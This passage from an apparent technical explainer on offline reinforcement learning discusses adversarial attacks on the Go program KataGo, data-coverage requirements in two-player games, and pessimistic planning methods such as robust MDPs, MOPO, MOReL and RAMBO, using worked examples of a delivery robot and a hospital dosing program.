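Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences more thoroughly in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). The first was KataGo's own continued training on cyclic positions. The second was nine rounds in which an attacker and a defender took turns training against each other. The third replaced the convolutional network, which processes the board through small local patches, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. They then trained new attackers against each defended program.

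| Defence | New attack | Defender's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on cyclic positions (December 2023) | Defender gives away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Training on cyclic positions (December 2023) | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Training on cyclic positions (May 2024) | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, by the last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
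| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, by a separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences had some effect. The separately trained attacker in the fifth row won only 4 per cent of games when the defender used 4,096 visits. *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the work by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that the attack in the second row won only 27 per cent at 65,536 visits. Learning to stop any one known attack also took relatively little computing power; in the nine-round contest, finding attacks took 18 times as much. But the attackers needed only one variation that the defender had not learned to handle, and human players could carry out several of these attacks themselves.

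More recent work has found similar weaknesses in other training methods and games. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that policies trained against a population of opponents were generally harder to exploit than one trained as a single player, but a new opponent trained against each frozen policy still learned to win more than half its games. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) studies an adversary that removes some of a player's available actions in simplified poker and other games. In the poker games, its advantage over removing actions at random grew from 2.2 times in a game with 50 states to 4.8 times in one with 5,531. Further training did not restore the victims' performance.

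### Why strength in ordinary play did not help

In a game, how often a policy visits each state depends on the opponent as well as the policy. A high win rate against ordinary opponents is therefore an average over the states those opponents produce. Ring-shaped groups were rare in KataGo's self-play, but a new opponent can make them appear in nearly every game without any change to KataGo's policy. An error that would affect one ordinary game in a thousand can then decide almost every game against that opponent.

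Self-play can prevent this by teaching a policy to punish its own mistakes, but it is not guaranteed to do so when the policy is a neural network. Idealised versions of self-play converge to an equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by switching. In a game where one player's gain is the other's loss, no opponent can exploit an equilibrium strategy. In practice, a player that misjudges rings does not try to surround them when it plays the other side, so both copies share the blind spot and the games seldom expose it. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause of the weakness, since the vision transformer had it too.

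Players of such games also cannot always be ranked in a single order of strength. The cyclic adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and amateurs beat the cyclic adversary. Testing KataGo against stronger and stronger ordinary players would therefore never have uncovered the problem. More search helped somewhat, but KataGo's search uses the same network to evaluate the positions it reaches, and many of those evaluations were wrong.

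Missing data can't be the whole explanation. Later versions of KataGo trained on many cyclic positions and still lost when the ring was a different size or had a different group of stones inside, differences that human players find trivial. The network seems to have learned the examples but not the general idea, so a state can look to a human like much of the training data and still be unlike that data for the network.

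These experiments give the strongest reason to plan for the literal worst case, because an opponent who can practise against a frozen copy of a policy doesn't have to wait for a rare mistake to happen by chance. The reason is weaker if nobody can obtain a copy or would gain from defeating it. In a hospital, for example, no opponent controls a patient's blood pressure to exploit mistakes in the program that sets the dose.

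### What the data must cover in a game

The players above gathered their own data, but the same difficulty is worse for an offline learner. For a single learner in an ordinary environment, records of one good policy can be enough, because they include the environment's responses to that policy and the environment will presumably respond the same way later. But an opponent may respond differently once the policy is in use.

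*When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?* (Cui and Du, 2022) shows what this means for the data, using a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The players each move once, at the same time. The entries below are the row player's rewards, which the column player tries to minimize.

| | Column player chooses $b_1$ | Column player chooses $b_2$ |
|---|---|---|
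| **Row player chooses $a_1$** | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| **Row player chooses $a_2$** | no data: 0 or 1 | 0.75 |

The dataset contains many plays of three of the combinations and none of $(a_2,b_1)$. Suppose the missing reward is 0. The row player can then guarantee 0.25 by choosing $a_1$, while $a_2$ guarantees nothing. The column player can hold the reward to 0.25 by choosing $b_1$. The equilibrium is therefore $(a_1,b_1)$, with a reward of 0.25.

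Now suppose the missing reward is 1. Choosing $a_2$ guarantees the row player at least 0.75, and the column player can hold the reward to 0.75 by choosing $b_2$, so the equilibrium is $(a_2,b_2)$. Both candidate pairs can appear in the dataset arbitrarily often, yet no algorithm can determine from the data which one is the equilibrium.

A pessimistic row player assumes that the missing reward is 0 and chooses $a_1$. This is correct if the reward is 0, and the data then include $a_1$ against both of the opponent's choices. If the reward is 1, the row player guarantees itself only 0.25 when it could have guaranteed 0.75. The data then lack the equilibrium strategy $a_2$ against $b_1$, so the row player can't see that $a_2$ is safe. Choosing between $a_1$ and $a_2$ by a coin toss would limit the shortfall to 0.125 in either case, and no other choice does better in both. The column player faces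 a matching shortfall of 0.125, and the two add up to the 0.25 that Cui and Du prove no learner can avoid.

A player needs data on its own equilibrium strategy against every strategy of the opponent. Finding both players' equilibrium strategies also requires data on the opponent's equilibrium strategy against every strategy of the first player. Cui and Du call these two requirements *unilateral concentration*, because only one player at a time departs from the equilibrium. They prove that no weaker coverage requirement is enough in general, and that a pessimistic method can find an approximate equilibrium when unilateral concentration holds.

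This is much less than covering every combination of actions. If each player has 100 actions and the equilibrium uses one action each, the requirement covers 199 of the 10,000 combinations. In a game with many moves, however, it includes every position any opponent could reach against the equilibrium strategy. Records of games between strong Go players fall far short of this because strong players do not try the cyclic attack. *Conservative Equilibrium Discovery in Offline Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats this kind of full coverage as infeasible in large games. When several strategies look close to an equilibrium, its method favors those for which the data give more certainty.

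The requirement is also hard to check. *Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization* (2026) objects that it is circular, because one has to know the equilibrium to determine whether the data are good enough to find it. A designer with a particular dataset therefore can't use the requirement as a test beforehand. The objection does not affect the two-game example, which shows that a dataset can be inadequate even if no one can tell.

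Private information can change how much data a learner needs. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimistic Minimax Learning for Public-Private Information Games under Unilateral Coverage*, study games such as auctions, in which each player knows something that the other doesn't. They construct a family of games in which each player has one of $K$ private types, such as how much a bidder values the item. In these games, the largest ratio between the frequencies that a learner needs and those in the data is $4K$, compared with $4K^2$ if both players could see everything. With other datasets, the comparison can go the other way. The difference arises because the equilibrium changes when players know less, so different data is needed.

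A method can need coverage without needing pessimism. *Beyond Pessimism* (Zhang, Chen and Jiang, 2026) considers games in which each player is penalized for moving away from a fixed reference policy. Its method still requires data on every one-sided departure from the equilibrium, but it fits the payoffs and solves the fitted game without lowering any uncertain estimate. Its error bound shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ for $n$ records, while the bound for earlier pessimistic methods in these games shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{n}$. A hundred times more data therefore divides the bound by about 100 instead of 10. *Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with KL Regularization* (2026) extends the approach to games with many moves.

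The penalty makes this possible because a small error in the estimated payoffs can then cause only a small change in the players' strategies. The penalty also changes the game, since the players may use only actions that the reference policy sometimes takes, and the equilibrium they find is for the game with the penalty included. If the reference policy never uses the strategy that would be best in the original game, this method will not find it.

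### When the observations are false

An attacker can also leave the environment alone and falsify what the policy observes. If someone tampers with the delivery robot's position sensor, the robot may turn left where its position estimate puts a doorway and fall down the stairs. The building hasn't changed, and the robot may have a perfect map of it. More records of the building would not help, because the uncertainty is about the robot's position.

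With hostile dynamics, by contrast, the robot knows where it is, but another party influences what happens next. *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees* (Ganguly, Pandit and Ghosh, 2026) describes a self-driving car trying to merge into a busy lane. An aggressive merge may provoke another driver to block it, while hesitation may encourage others to speed up and close the gap. The next state depends jointly on the car's action and those of the other drivers. A fixed list of plausible environments does not capture this well, because the other drivers react to the car's policy.

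Under uncertainty, the method plans for the worst behaviour from other drivers but assumes that the car and the road will respond favourably. It can make this optimistic assumption because its learner, unlike an offline one, can keep driving and correct its mistakes.

*Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng, 2026) examines false observations. It starts from an earlier defence that lists every state the agent could be in, given its observations and actions so far. For each action, the defence finds the lowest value across the listed states, then takes the action whose lowest value is highest. It uses this worst-case reasoning both when it learns the values and when it chooses actions. Venkatesh and colleagues wanted to know which of these two uses provides the protection.

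Their main test is a grid of 25 cells. The agent receives a reward of −1 for each step, +10 for reaching a cell with gold and −10 for reaching a cell with a bomb. An episode ends at the gold or the bomb, or after 1,000 steps. At each step, the attacker may report the agent's true cell or one next to it. The researchers learned one set of values with worst-case targets and another with the ordinary Q-learning target, both from data gathered under attack. They then tried each set with ordinary and with worst-case action choice, in 500 training runs. For each run, they took the worst result across 21 trained attackers and a test without an attacker. The last column below gives the average of these worst results.

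| How the values were learned | How actions were chosen | Average return, no attacker | Average worst return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning, no attacks | Ordinary | 7 | -969 |
| Ordinary target, data gathered under attack | Ordinary | 7 | -950 |
| Ordinary target, data gathered under attack | Worst-case | -732 | -848 |
| Worst-case target, data gathered under attack | Ordinary | -15 | -976 |
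| Worst-case target, data gathered under attack | Worst-case | -687 | -744 |

Worst-case action choice gave the better worst result in 89.6 per cent of runs with worst-case values and in 76.4 per cent with ordinary values. Venkatesh and colleagues conclude that most of the protection comes from how the agent chooses its actions. The averages support a slightly narrower conclusion. Worst-case learning gave no benefit on its own, but it added about 104 points when combined with worst-case action choice, which had gained as much with ordinary values.

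Without an attacker, pessimism lowered the average return from about 7 to -687. The agent did not know that its observations were true, so at each step it had an average of 3.6 possible positions, and on such a small grid one of them was often next to the bomb. The agent kept avoiding a danger that wasn't there, and about 70 per cent of its episodes ran to the limit of 1,000 steps. The learned values did not cause the drop in most runs, because choosing actions in the ordinary way with the same values gave a median return of about 7. In 268 of the 500 runs, the fully pessimistic agent's worst result came when nobody was attacking it.

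Pessimism lowered scores without an attacker much less in the other two environments. On a continuous version of the grid, the fully pessimistic agent averaged 3.7 without an attacker, compared with 4.1 for ordinary Q-learning. Against attackers that searched for the most harmful false reading, it averaged 2.0, while ordinary Q-learning averaged -20.8. In CartPole, a standard task of balancing a pole on a cart, both agents earned the maximum of 500 without an attacker. When random errors disturbed the observations, the pessimistic agent averaged 484 and the ordinary one 291. These results come from only ten training runs on the grid and five in CartPole.

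In CartPole, worst-case action choice also worked with values that had never been trained under attack. It kept the return at 500 under the random errors, which again suggests that the choice of action matters most. However, the extra computation made each decision take about 34 times as long in CartPole and about 7 times as long on the small grid.

Venkatesh and colleagues suspect that performance suffered so much on the small grid because a false reading of one cell is a large error on a map only five cells wide. They have not tested this on a larger map. They suggest using the worst-case rule only when many states remain possible or the best actions have similar values, and acting normally otherwise.

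## How does pessimistic planning work?

A pessimistic planner gives each policy a score, which is the policy's value in the worst plausible environment, and then chooses the policy with the highest score. As Ni and colleagues write it, the planner solves

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{m\in\mathcal{M}_D}\;V_m(\pi)$$

Here $\mathcal{M}_D$ is the plausible set for the dataset $D$, and $V_m(\pi)$ is the value of policy $\pi$ in environment $m$. The formula describes a game in which the planner first commits to a policy, and then an imaginary opponent, which theorists call nature, picks the plausible environment where that policy has the lowest value.

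The delivery robot scores the corridor 6 and the shortcut -20, so it takes the corridor. The learned model's prediction of 10 for the shortcut does not affect the decision. If the shortcut is actually worth 10, the robot never finds out, because it never enters the wing.

### Which environments count as plausible

If the plausible set is too small, it may leave out the true environment, and the scores will then be higher than the returns the policies actually get. If the set is too large, almost every policy gets a very low score, and the planner has little basis for choosing between them.

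A common approach is to include every environment within a certain distance of the best-fitting model. One measure is the *total variation* distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two models give to the same event. Suppose the hospital's records show the standard dose working half the time, and the designers allow a distance of 0.1. Nature may then shift at most 0.1 of the probability from one outcome to another. The distance needed to include the true environment shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ records, so quadrupling the records halves it. For an action with no records, the distance needed is 1, which allows any outcome.

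A decision process with a set of environments in place of a single one is called a *robust* Markov decision process. In the usual version, nature chooses separately for each state-action pair. Shazman, Lev-Yehudi and colleagues (2025), in *Online Robust Planning under Model Uncertainty*, give the resulting equation for the value of a state:

$$V(s)=\max_{a}\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\min_{p\,\in\,\mathcal{P}_{s,a}}\sum_{s'}p(s')\,V(s')\Big]$$

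The set $\mathcal{P}_{s,a}$ contains the plausible probability distributions over the next state after action $a$ in state $s$. The planner can find the worst case for one state-action pair at a time, which makes the problem much easier to solve.

In the hospital, the worst outcome is an overload from which the patient's pressure never recovers, which has a value of 0. Nature does the most harm by moving 0.1 of probability from normal pressure, worth 10, to an overload. The value of the standard dose at low pressure then satisfies $V = 0.9\times(0.4\times 10+0.5\times V+0.1\times 0)$, which gives about 6.5 instead of 8.2. The double dose has no records, so nature can choose an overload every time. That gives the double dose a value of 0, so the program gives the standard dose.

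Separate choices can produce an environment that nobody considers possible. Suppose another of the robot's routes goes through two passages and scores 12 if both are clear. Each blocked passage lowers the score by 4. The designers know that a cleaning crew is blocking exactly one passage, but they don't know which. The route scores 8 either way, which is better than the corridor. If nature chooses separately for each passage, however, it blocks both, the score falls to 4 and the robot stays in the corridor. Shazman and colleagues acknowledge that separate choices make their planner overly conservative.

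The alternative is to make nature choose one whole environment. Uehara and Sun (2021), in *Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage*, developed the theory of this version. Its plausible set contains every model $m$ that stays close to the best-fitting model $\hat m$ on average over the dataset:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\Big[\mathrm{TV}\big(\hat m(s,a),\,m(s,a)\big)^2\Big]\le\xi$$

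TV is the total variation distance, and $\xi$ is a small allowance that the designers choose. If $\xi$ is 0.0001, a pair that makes up half the records can differ from the best-fitting model by at most 0.014. A pair that appears once in 10,000 records can differ by 1, so nature may do anything there. But that would use up the whole allowance, so every other recorded pair would have to match the best-fitting model exactly. Pairs with no records don't count towards the average, so nature can choose the worst for all of them.

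### Subtracting a penalty

Searching through whole environments is rarely practical. Many methods instead lower the predicted value of each action by an amount that depends on how uncertain the prediction is.

Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, call their version pessimistic value iteration. It applies to tasks with a fixed number of steps, $H$, and rewards between 0 and 1. The program starts at the last step and works backwards. For each state and action, it uses the records to estimate the reward plus the value of the next state, and then subtracts a penalty $\Gamma_h(s,a)$:

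$$\hat Q_h(s,a)=\Big[\hat r_h(s,a)+\sum_{s'}\hat p_h(s'|s,a)\,\hat V_{h+1}(s')-\Gamma_h(s,a)\Big]_{0}^{H-h+1}$$

The limits on the bracket raise any negative result to 0 and lower any result above $H-h+1$ to that value, which is the largest total reward possible in the remaining steps. The program then picks the action with the highest result, records that result as the value of the state, and moves back one step.

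The penalty has to be at least as large as the error in the estimate, with high probability, for every state, action and step at once. When it is, subtracting the penalty gives an estimate no higher than the true value. The planner can still reject a good action because its estimate is uncertain, but overestimation can no longer lead it to choose a bad one.

Jin and colleagues work out a penalty for environments in which rewards and transitions depend linearly on known features of each state and action. If $\phi(s,a)$ is the list of features and $\Lambda$ sums up the features in the records, the penalty is

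$$\Gamma(s,a)=\beta\sqrt{\phi(s,a)^{\top}\Lambda^{-1}\phi(s,a)},\qquad \Lambda=I+\sum_{i}\phi(s_i,a_i)\,\phi(s_i,a_i)^{\top}$$

The number $\beta$ sets the overall strength of the penalty. If every pair has its own feature, the penalty for a pair with $N$ records is $\beta/\sqrt{N+1}$. When pairs share features, a pair that never occurs in the data can still have a small penalty if other records cover its features well. Programs that collect their own data often add a similar term as a bonus so that they try uncertain actions, whereas Jin and colleagues subtract it.

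In pessimistic planning, bootstrapping spreads the effect of penalties backward, just as it spreads overestimates in naive planning. Suppose the robot has often turned into the doorway of the unsurveyed wing and then turned back. The turn itself has almost no penalty because it appears in many records. But the states beyond the doorway have large penalties and therefore low values. Bootstrapping passes these low values back to the turn, so the robot avoids the doorway.

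### The thousand actions again

The penalty solves the example of Buckman and colleagues, in which naive planning almost always picked a bad action out of 1,000. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, limits how far an average of independent results between 0 and 1 is likely to be from the true average. If an action has an average of $\hat\mu$ over $n$ trials, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ its true average is no lower than

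$$\hat\mu-\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

Suppose the planner accepts a one-in-a-million chance of error for each action. The chance that any of the 1,000 bounds is wrong is then at most one in a thousand. The planner subtracts about 0.026 from the average reward of the good action, which has 10,000 trials. An observed average of 0.99 gives a lower bound of about 0.964, and even an unusually poor average of 0.98 would give 0.954. For a bad action with a single successful trial, the planner subtracts about 2.6. The result is negative, so the bound is 0, the lowest possible reward, and the pessimistic planner picks the good action.

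A rival action with no failures would need about 5,250 successes to overtake a bound of 0.964. An action that has succeeded six times out of six gets a bound of 0, partly because Hoeffding's inequality is crude for small samples. An exact calculation gives a bound of 0.1, because an action that works a tenth of the time has a one-in-a-million chance of succeeding six times in a row. A better formula can therefore make the planner less cautious without increasing the risk of error.

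The robot's average of 6 for the corridor also comes from a limited number of trips, so the same calculation applies to it. If payoffs range from -20 to 10, the subtraction is 30 times as large as for results between 0 and 1. After 10,000 trips, the corridor's lower bound is about 5.2. After 100 trips, it is about -1.9, which is still far better than the shortcut's -20.

### Penalties inside a learned model

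Counting records doesn't work well when the states are camera images or joint angles, because the same state hardly ever occurs twice. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, apply a penalty to a neural network model of the environment. They lower the reward at every step of the simulation:

$$\tilde r(s,a)=r(s,a)-\lambda\,u(s,a)$$

An ordinary learning algorithm then trains a policy in the simulation with the lowered rewards. In the theory, $u(s,a)$ is an upper limit on the distance between the model's prediction and the truth, and $\lambda$ converts this distance into reward.

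Yu and colleagues choose $\lambda$ using an exact formula for how much a model overestimates a policy. For each state-action pair that the policy visits in the simulation, the formula takes the average value of the next state according to the model and subtracts its average value in the true environment. The overestimate is the discounted sum of these differences, multiplied by $\gamma$. In the hospital, every state is worth between 0 and 10, so a prediction that misplaces a tenth of the probability can add at most 0.9 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.9 to the overestimate. Therefore, $\lambda$ should be 0.9 / 0.1 = 9.

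If the program uses $u = 0.1$ for the standard dose at low pressure, the dose's value falls from 8.2 to 6.5, as in the robust calculation. For the double dose, the model may be completely wrong, so $u$ is 1 and the penalty is 9. A model that predicts instant recovery gives the double dose a value of 9, which the penalty reduces to 0.

The two calculations agree because both assume that an error replaces the best outcome with the worst. If the doctors can rule out an overload from the standard dose, the worst nature can do is reduce the success rate to 40 per cent, and the robust value rises to 7.8. The penalty method still gives 6.5, because $\lambda$ doesn't depend on which errors are possible.

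In practice, nobody has a reliable upper limit on a neural network's error, so Yu and colleagues estimate it with heuristics. The basic method is still in use. For example, *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) combines the same kind of penalty with a different learning algorithm to train policies for real robots.

### A halting state

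MOReL, the method of Kidambi and colleagues, divides all state-action pairs into known and unknown. A pair is known if the designers can guarantee that the model's prediction is within a distance $\alpha$ of the truth. All other pairs are unknown, even if the model predicts them correctly. A pair that never occurs in the data can still be known, because the model may predict it reliably from similar pairs.

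The method then changes the simulation so that any unknown pair leads to an extra state called HALT. Known pairs still work as the model predicts. HALT gives a reward of $-\kappa$ at every step, and the policy can never leave it. With $\kappa = 1$ and a discount factor of 0.9, HALT has a value of -10. A double dose at low pressure leads there in the next hour, so the double dose has a value of 0.9 × (-10) = -9, which is worse than anything that could happen to a real patient under the hospital's rewards. Finally, a planner searches for the best policy in the altered simulation, sometimes starting from a policy that imitates the data.

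MOPO is more flexible than MOReL. Suppose two well-mapped corridors are separated by one metre of unsurveyed floor. In MOReL's simulation, the robot's first step onto that floor ends the trip. In MOPO's, the robot receives a penalty for crossing but can continue on familiar ground. The crossing may be worthwhile if the far corridor is much shorter. Yu and colleagues give this as a possible advantage of their softer penalty.

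The halting state has its own advantage because it keeps a simulated trip from continuing into a region where the model's errors accumulate, and the program doesn't need to estimate the value of states there. Ni and colleagues think this is why MOReL can simulate trips of up to 500 steps, while MOPO usually limits them to between one and five.

### Training the model against the policy

MOPO and MOReL change the rewards but not the model's predictions in the known region. *RAMBO-RL* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2022) comes closer to the original game by training the model itself to act as nature. The method is based on Uehara and Sun's formulation, in which nature picks one whole environment.

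The program first fits a model to the records in the ordinary way. It then repeats two updates. In the first, it simulates short trips of two or five steps from recorded states and improves the policy on a mixture of simulated and real data. In the second, it adjusts the model $m$ to reduce the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(m)=\lambda\,V_m(\pi)-\mathbb{E}_{(s,a,r,s')\sim D}\big[\log m(s',r\mid s,a)\big]$$

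The last term is the usual measure of fit, which is low when the model gives a high probability to what actually happened. The first term is the value of the current policy in the model, so reducing the loss also lowers that value. To reduce the first term, the program compares each simulated outcome with the action's expected value. It then adjusts the model to make worse-than-expected outcomes more likely and better ones less likely.

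Suppose the robot's first model predicts a payoff of 10 for the shortcut. The policy sends the robot through the wing, and each model update lowers the predicted payoff there because no recorded trips keep it up. The updates also push down the corridor's predicted payoff while the policy uses it, but the recorded trips keep that prediction close to 6. After enough rounds, the shortcut's predicted payoff falls below the corridor's, and the policy switches to the corridor. The simulated trips then no longer enter the wing, so later updates do little to lower the payoff there. The method works once the shortcut's prediction falls below 6, even if it never reaches -20.

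The training only approximates the game. A fixed weight $\lambda$ replaces the limit on how far the model may move from the data, and gradual updates may never find the worst model. The weight is also very small. Rigter and colleagues tried three settings, two with a weight of 0.0003 and one with a weight of 0, which turns the pessimism off. Training also can't change the model's predictions for the wing and the corridor fully independently, because the same neural network parameters produce both.

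Because the training is gradual, the policy starts out optimistic and becomes cautious over time. In a small test problem, Rigter and colleagues found that this made the policy less likely to settle early on a mediocre action. A method that penalises unfamiliar actions from the start can create low-value gaps between groups of recorded actions, and a policy that improves by small steps may be unable to cross them.

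### Learning only from recorded actions

Some methods need neither a model nor a measure of uncertainty. They change the Q-learning update so that its maximum covers only actions that occur in the dataset:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow r+\gamma\max_{a':\,(s',a')\in D}Q(s',a')$$

In the hospital, a baseless estimate of 12 for the double dose raised the value of the standard dose from 8.2 to 9.9. The restricted update excludes the double dose from the calculation, so the value stays at 8.2.

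This looks like simple caution about data, but Ni and colleagues prove that it is a case of planning for the worst. They define a plausible set in which recorded pairs behave exactly as in the dataset. Every other pair leads to a state that the policy can't leave, with any reward between $-r_{\max}$ and $r_{\max}$. Nature picks $-r_{\max}$ at every step, which gives the unrecorded pair a value of

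$$-\frac{r_{\max}}{1-\gamma}$$

No policy can do worse than this, so the maximum can always be taken over recorded actions alone, and the robust equation reduces to the restricted update. Fujimoto and colleagues had shown that Q-learning with a table treats an unrecorded action as ending the episode with a payoff equal to the action's initial value. The restricted update has the same effect as setting that initial value to the lowest possible value for every unrecorded action.

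The proof also shows that the protection does not extend to recorded pairs. The plausible set contains no uncertainty about them, so the planner treats a single lucky record as fully reliable. In the thousand-action example, every action has at least one trial, so the restriction would change nothing and the planner would still pick one of the bad actions whose only trial succeeded. A method of this kind needs an additional penalty for pairs with few records.

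### How a program estimates its own uncertainty

MOPO and MOReL both need a number that is high where the model lacks data. This number usually comes from an ensemble, a group of networks trained on the same dataset. Kidambi and colleagues train four networks, each with different random starting weights and a different order of training examples. All four have to fit the records, so their predictions nearly agree where records are plentiful, but training doesn't force them to agree elsewhere. MOReL takes the largest distance between any two of the four predictions and treats the state-action pair as unknown if this distance exceeds a threshold.

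MOPO uses a different estimate, based on networks that each predict a spread of next states as well as an average. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) describes the penalty as the largest standard deviation that any network in the ensemble predicts. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* treats this penalty as disagreement caused by limited data, but Ni and colleagues describe it as a measure of randomness in the environment.

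A network's predicted spread mainly estimates how much outcomes vary. A slot machine that pays out half the time has a large spread even after a million recorded plays, so a penalty on spread would lower a planner's score for that machine even though its odds are well established. The spread may also grow where there is little data, but this isn't guaranteed.

Ni and colleagues show that a penalty on variation can still be a form of worst-case planning. Suppose nature may choose any environment but pays a price, with weight $\alpha$, for moving away from the model $\hat m$. If the price is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, then the value of the next state in the worst case is approximately

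$$\mathbb{E}_{\hat m}[V]-\frac{1}{2\alpha}\mathrm{Var}_{\hat m}[V]$$

Suppose the standard dose leads to a state worth 10 or a state worth 8.2 with equal chances. The variance is 0.81, so with $\alpha = 1$ the penalty is about 0.4. When the outcomes differ more, nature can lower the expected value more with the same small change in the odds. But the formula uses the same $\alpha$ everywhere, however many records there are, so variance alone doesn't identify the poorly visited states.

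Disagreement between average predictions is a better measure of missing data, but it can fail far from the data because the networks in an ensemble usually have the same design and inputs. For example, an ensemble of the networks that Aguilar and colleagues trained on sine and cosine inputs would presumably agree on continuing the sine wave. If the true curve were the polynomial, they would all be wrong and the detector would not flag the error. Similarly, networks whose predictions drift towards a constant far from the data may all drift towards the same constant, so their disagreement could shrink with distance when it ought to grow.

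Searching many routes makes such failures more likely to affect the planner's choice. Suppose a detector wrongly passes one bad route in 1,000, and the search compares 10,000 bad routes with inflated predictions. About ten will pass, and the planner will choose one of them if its predicted value is the highest. This is the optimiser's curse again, except that a bad route now needs errors in both its predicted value and its estimated uncertainty to be chosen. These errors may well occur together, because the same networks produce both numbers.

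Ni and colleagues found that five networks, a common number, were too few for long simulated trips, so they used 100. Using more networks gives a steadier measure of disagreement, but it can't reveal an error that all the networks share. Rigter and colleagues train the model against the policy instead, partly because they consider such uncertainty estimates unreliable.

Someone also has to choose how pessimistic the planner is, by setting $\lambda$ or the threshold for unknown pairs. Rigter and colleagues report that developers of model-based offline methods most often tune this by testing the resulting policies in the true environment. A hospital could not do that with untested treatments, so Rigter and colleagues also tried a rule that uses only the size and stability of the value estimates during training, which performed slightly worse.

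### Worst-case planning in selected states

A planner that is equally pessimistic everywhere may gain no protection from its pessimism. Suppose the robot can choose between two ten-step routes that pay only at the end. The first is well mapped and pays 6. The second has a predicted payoff of 8, but two of its steps cross unsurveyed floor. If nature can cause a failure worth 0 with probability 0.2 at every step, then, ignoring discounting, each step multiplies a route's value by 0.8. Over ten steps the first route's value falls to about 0.64 and the second's to about 0.86, so the robot still takes the risky route. If nature can interfere only on the two unsurveyed steps, the first route keeps its value of 6 while the second falls to about 5.1, and the robot takes the safe route.

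Shazman and colleagues use this selective approach in a method called Robust Sparse Sampling. At each decision, it looks ahead from the current state instead of computing a policy for all states in advance. It draws several possible next states for each action from the model, then several more from each of those, down to a fixed depth. The ordinary version averages the values of the sampled states, whereas the robust version finds the lowest average that nature could produce by changing the probabilities within a total variation distance of $\rho$.

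The worst case is easy to calculate if the environment has a failure state with a value of 0. Nature replaces the best outcomes with failure, up to a share $\rho$ of the total probability. Suppose the program draws ten next states, five worth 10 and five worth 8, for an average of 9. With $\rho = 0.2$, nature replaces two of the states worth 10 with failures, and the average falls to 7. The program only has to sort the sampled values, which adds little computation to the search.

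In their experiments, Shazman and colleagues use the robust calculation in states where the model is uncertain and the ordinary average everywhere else. The first test is an icy grid of 64 cells, some of which are holes. The agent moves in the intended direction only 40 per cent of the time and otherwise slips sideways. The planner's model is correct in most cells but underestimates the slipping next to holes. The second test is CartPole, a pole-balancing task, with a narrow strip of track where the pole is much less stable than the model predicts. The robust planner did better than the ordinary one when the model's errors were large, but in CartPole it did worse when they were small.

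The search takes a lot of computation because each level multiplies the number of sampled states. On the grid, with four actions and 50 samples for each, looking three steps ahead requires about eight million samples per decision. The designers also have to supply $\rho$, which Shazman and colleagues describe as hard to estimate in real applications.

The planner also needs a list of uncertain states. In these tests the researchers marked them in advance, since they had introduced the model's errors themselves. Designers with a real dataset would need an ensemble or some other detector to identify these states, and the planner would treat the model's predictions as correct in any dangerous state the detector missed.

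## What does pessimistic planning guarantee?

Pessimistic planning comes with a guarantee when every policy's score is a lower bound, meaning that it is no higher than the policy's true value. In the two-term bound of Buckman and colleagues, the second term is the largest overestimate of any policy. Lower bounds never overestimate, so that term disappears and only the first remains:

$$V(\pi^*)-V(\hat\pi)\;\le\;\min_{\pi}\Big\{\big[V(\pi^*)-V(\pi)\big]+\big[V(\pi)-\underline{V}(\pi)\big]\Big\}$$

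Here $\underline{V}(\pi)$ is the score of policy $\pi$, a lower bound on its value, and $\hat\pi$ is the policy with the highest score. Suppose the robot's corridor is worth 6 and has a score of 5.2 after 10,000 trips, while the shortcut is worth 10 but has a score of -20. Using the shortcut as the comparison bounds the robot's loss at 30, because the shortcut's score is 30 below its value. Using the corridor gives a tighter bound of 4.8, because the corridor is worth 4 less than the shortcut and its score is 0.8 too low. The robot takes the corridor, which has the higher score, so its actual loss is 4.

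Every policy's score still has to be a lower bound. The planner can ensure this without more data by lowering the scores of policies it knows little about, whereas naive planning needs accurate predictions for every policy.

Subtracting the same amount from every prediction doesn't change which policy ranks first. If the designers subtract 30, the shortcut's prediction falls from 10 to -20 and the corridor's from 6 to -24. Both are now valid lower bounds, but the robot still chooses the shortcut and loses 26 if there is a staircase. In the formula, the overestimate has gone, but the corridor's underestimate has grown from 0 to 30. Buckman and colleagues call this uniform penalty blind pessimism. A penalty can change the decision only if it differs between policies, and it helps only if it is larger where there is little data.

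### Why one good policy is enough

Uehara and Sun use a short argument to show which policies the data must cover. Let $\pi$ be any policy that the designers would like to match. The chosen policy has the highest score, and its true value is at least as high as its score, so

$$V(\hat\pi)\;\ge\;\underline{V}(\hat\pi)\;\ge\;\underline{V}(\pi)$$

The chosen policy can therefore be worse than $\pi$ by at most the amount the planner underestimates $\pi$. This bound holds even if the data do not cover the chosen policy, whereas Ross and Bagnell's bound for naive planning also depends on the chosen policy's coverage ratio, which can be infinite.

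Uehara and Sun then work out how many records this takes. Let $\mathcal{M}$ be their planner's set of candidate models, which must include the true environment. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $n$ independent records, the following holds with probability at least $1-\delta$ for every policy $\pi$ at once:

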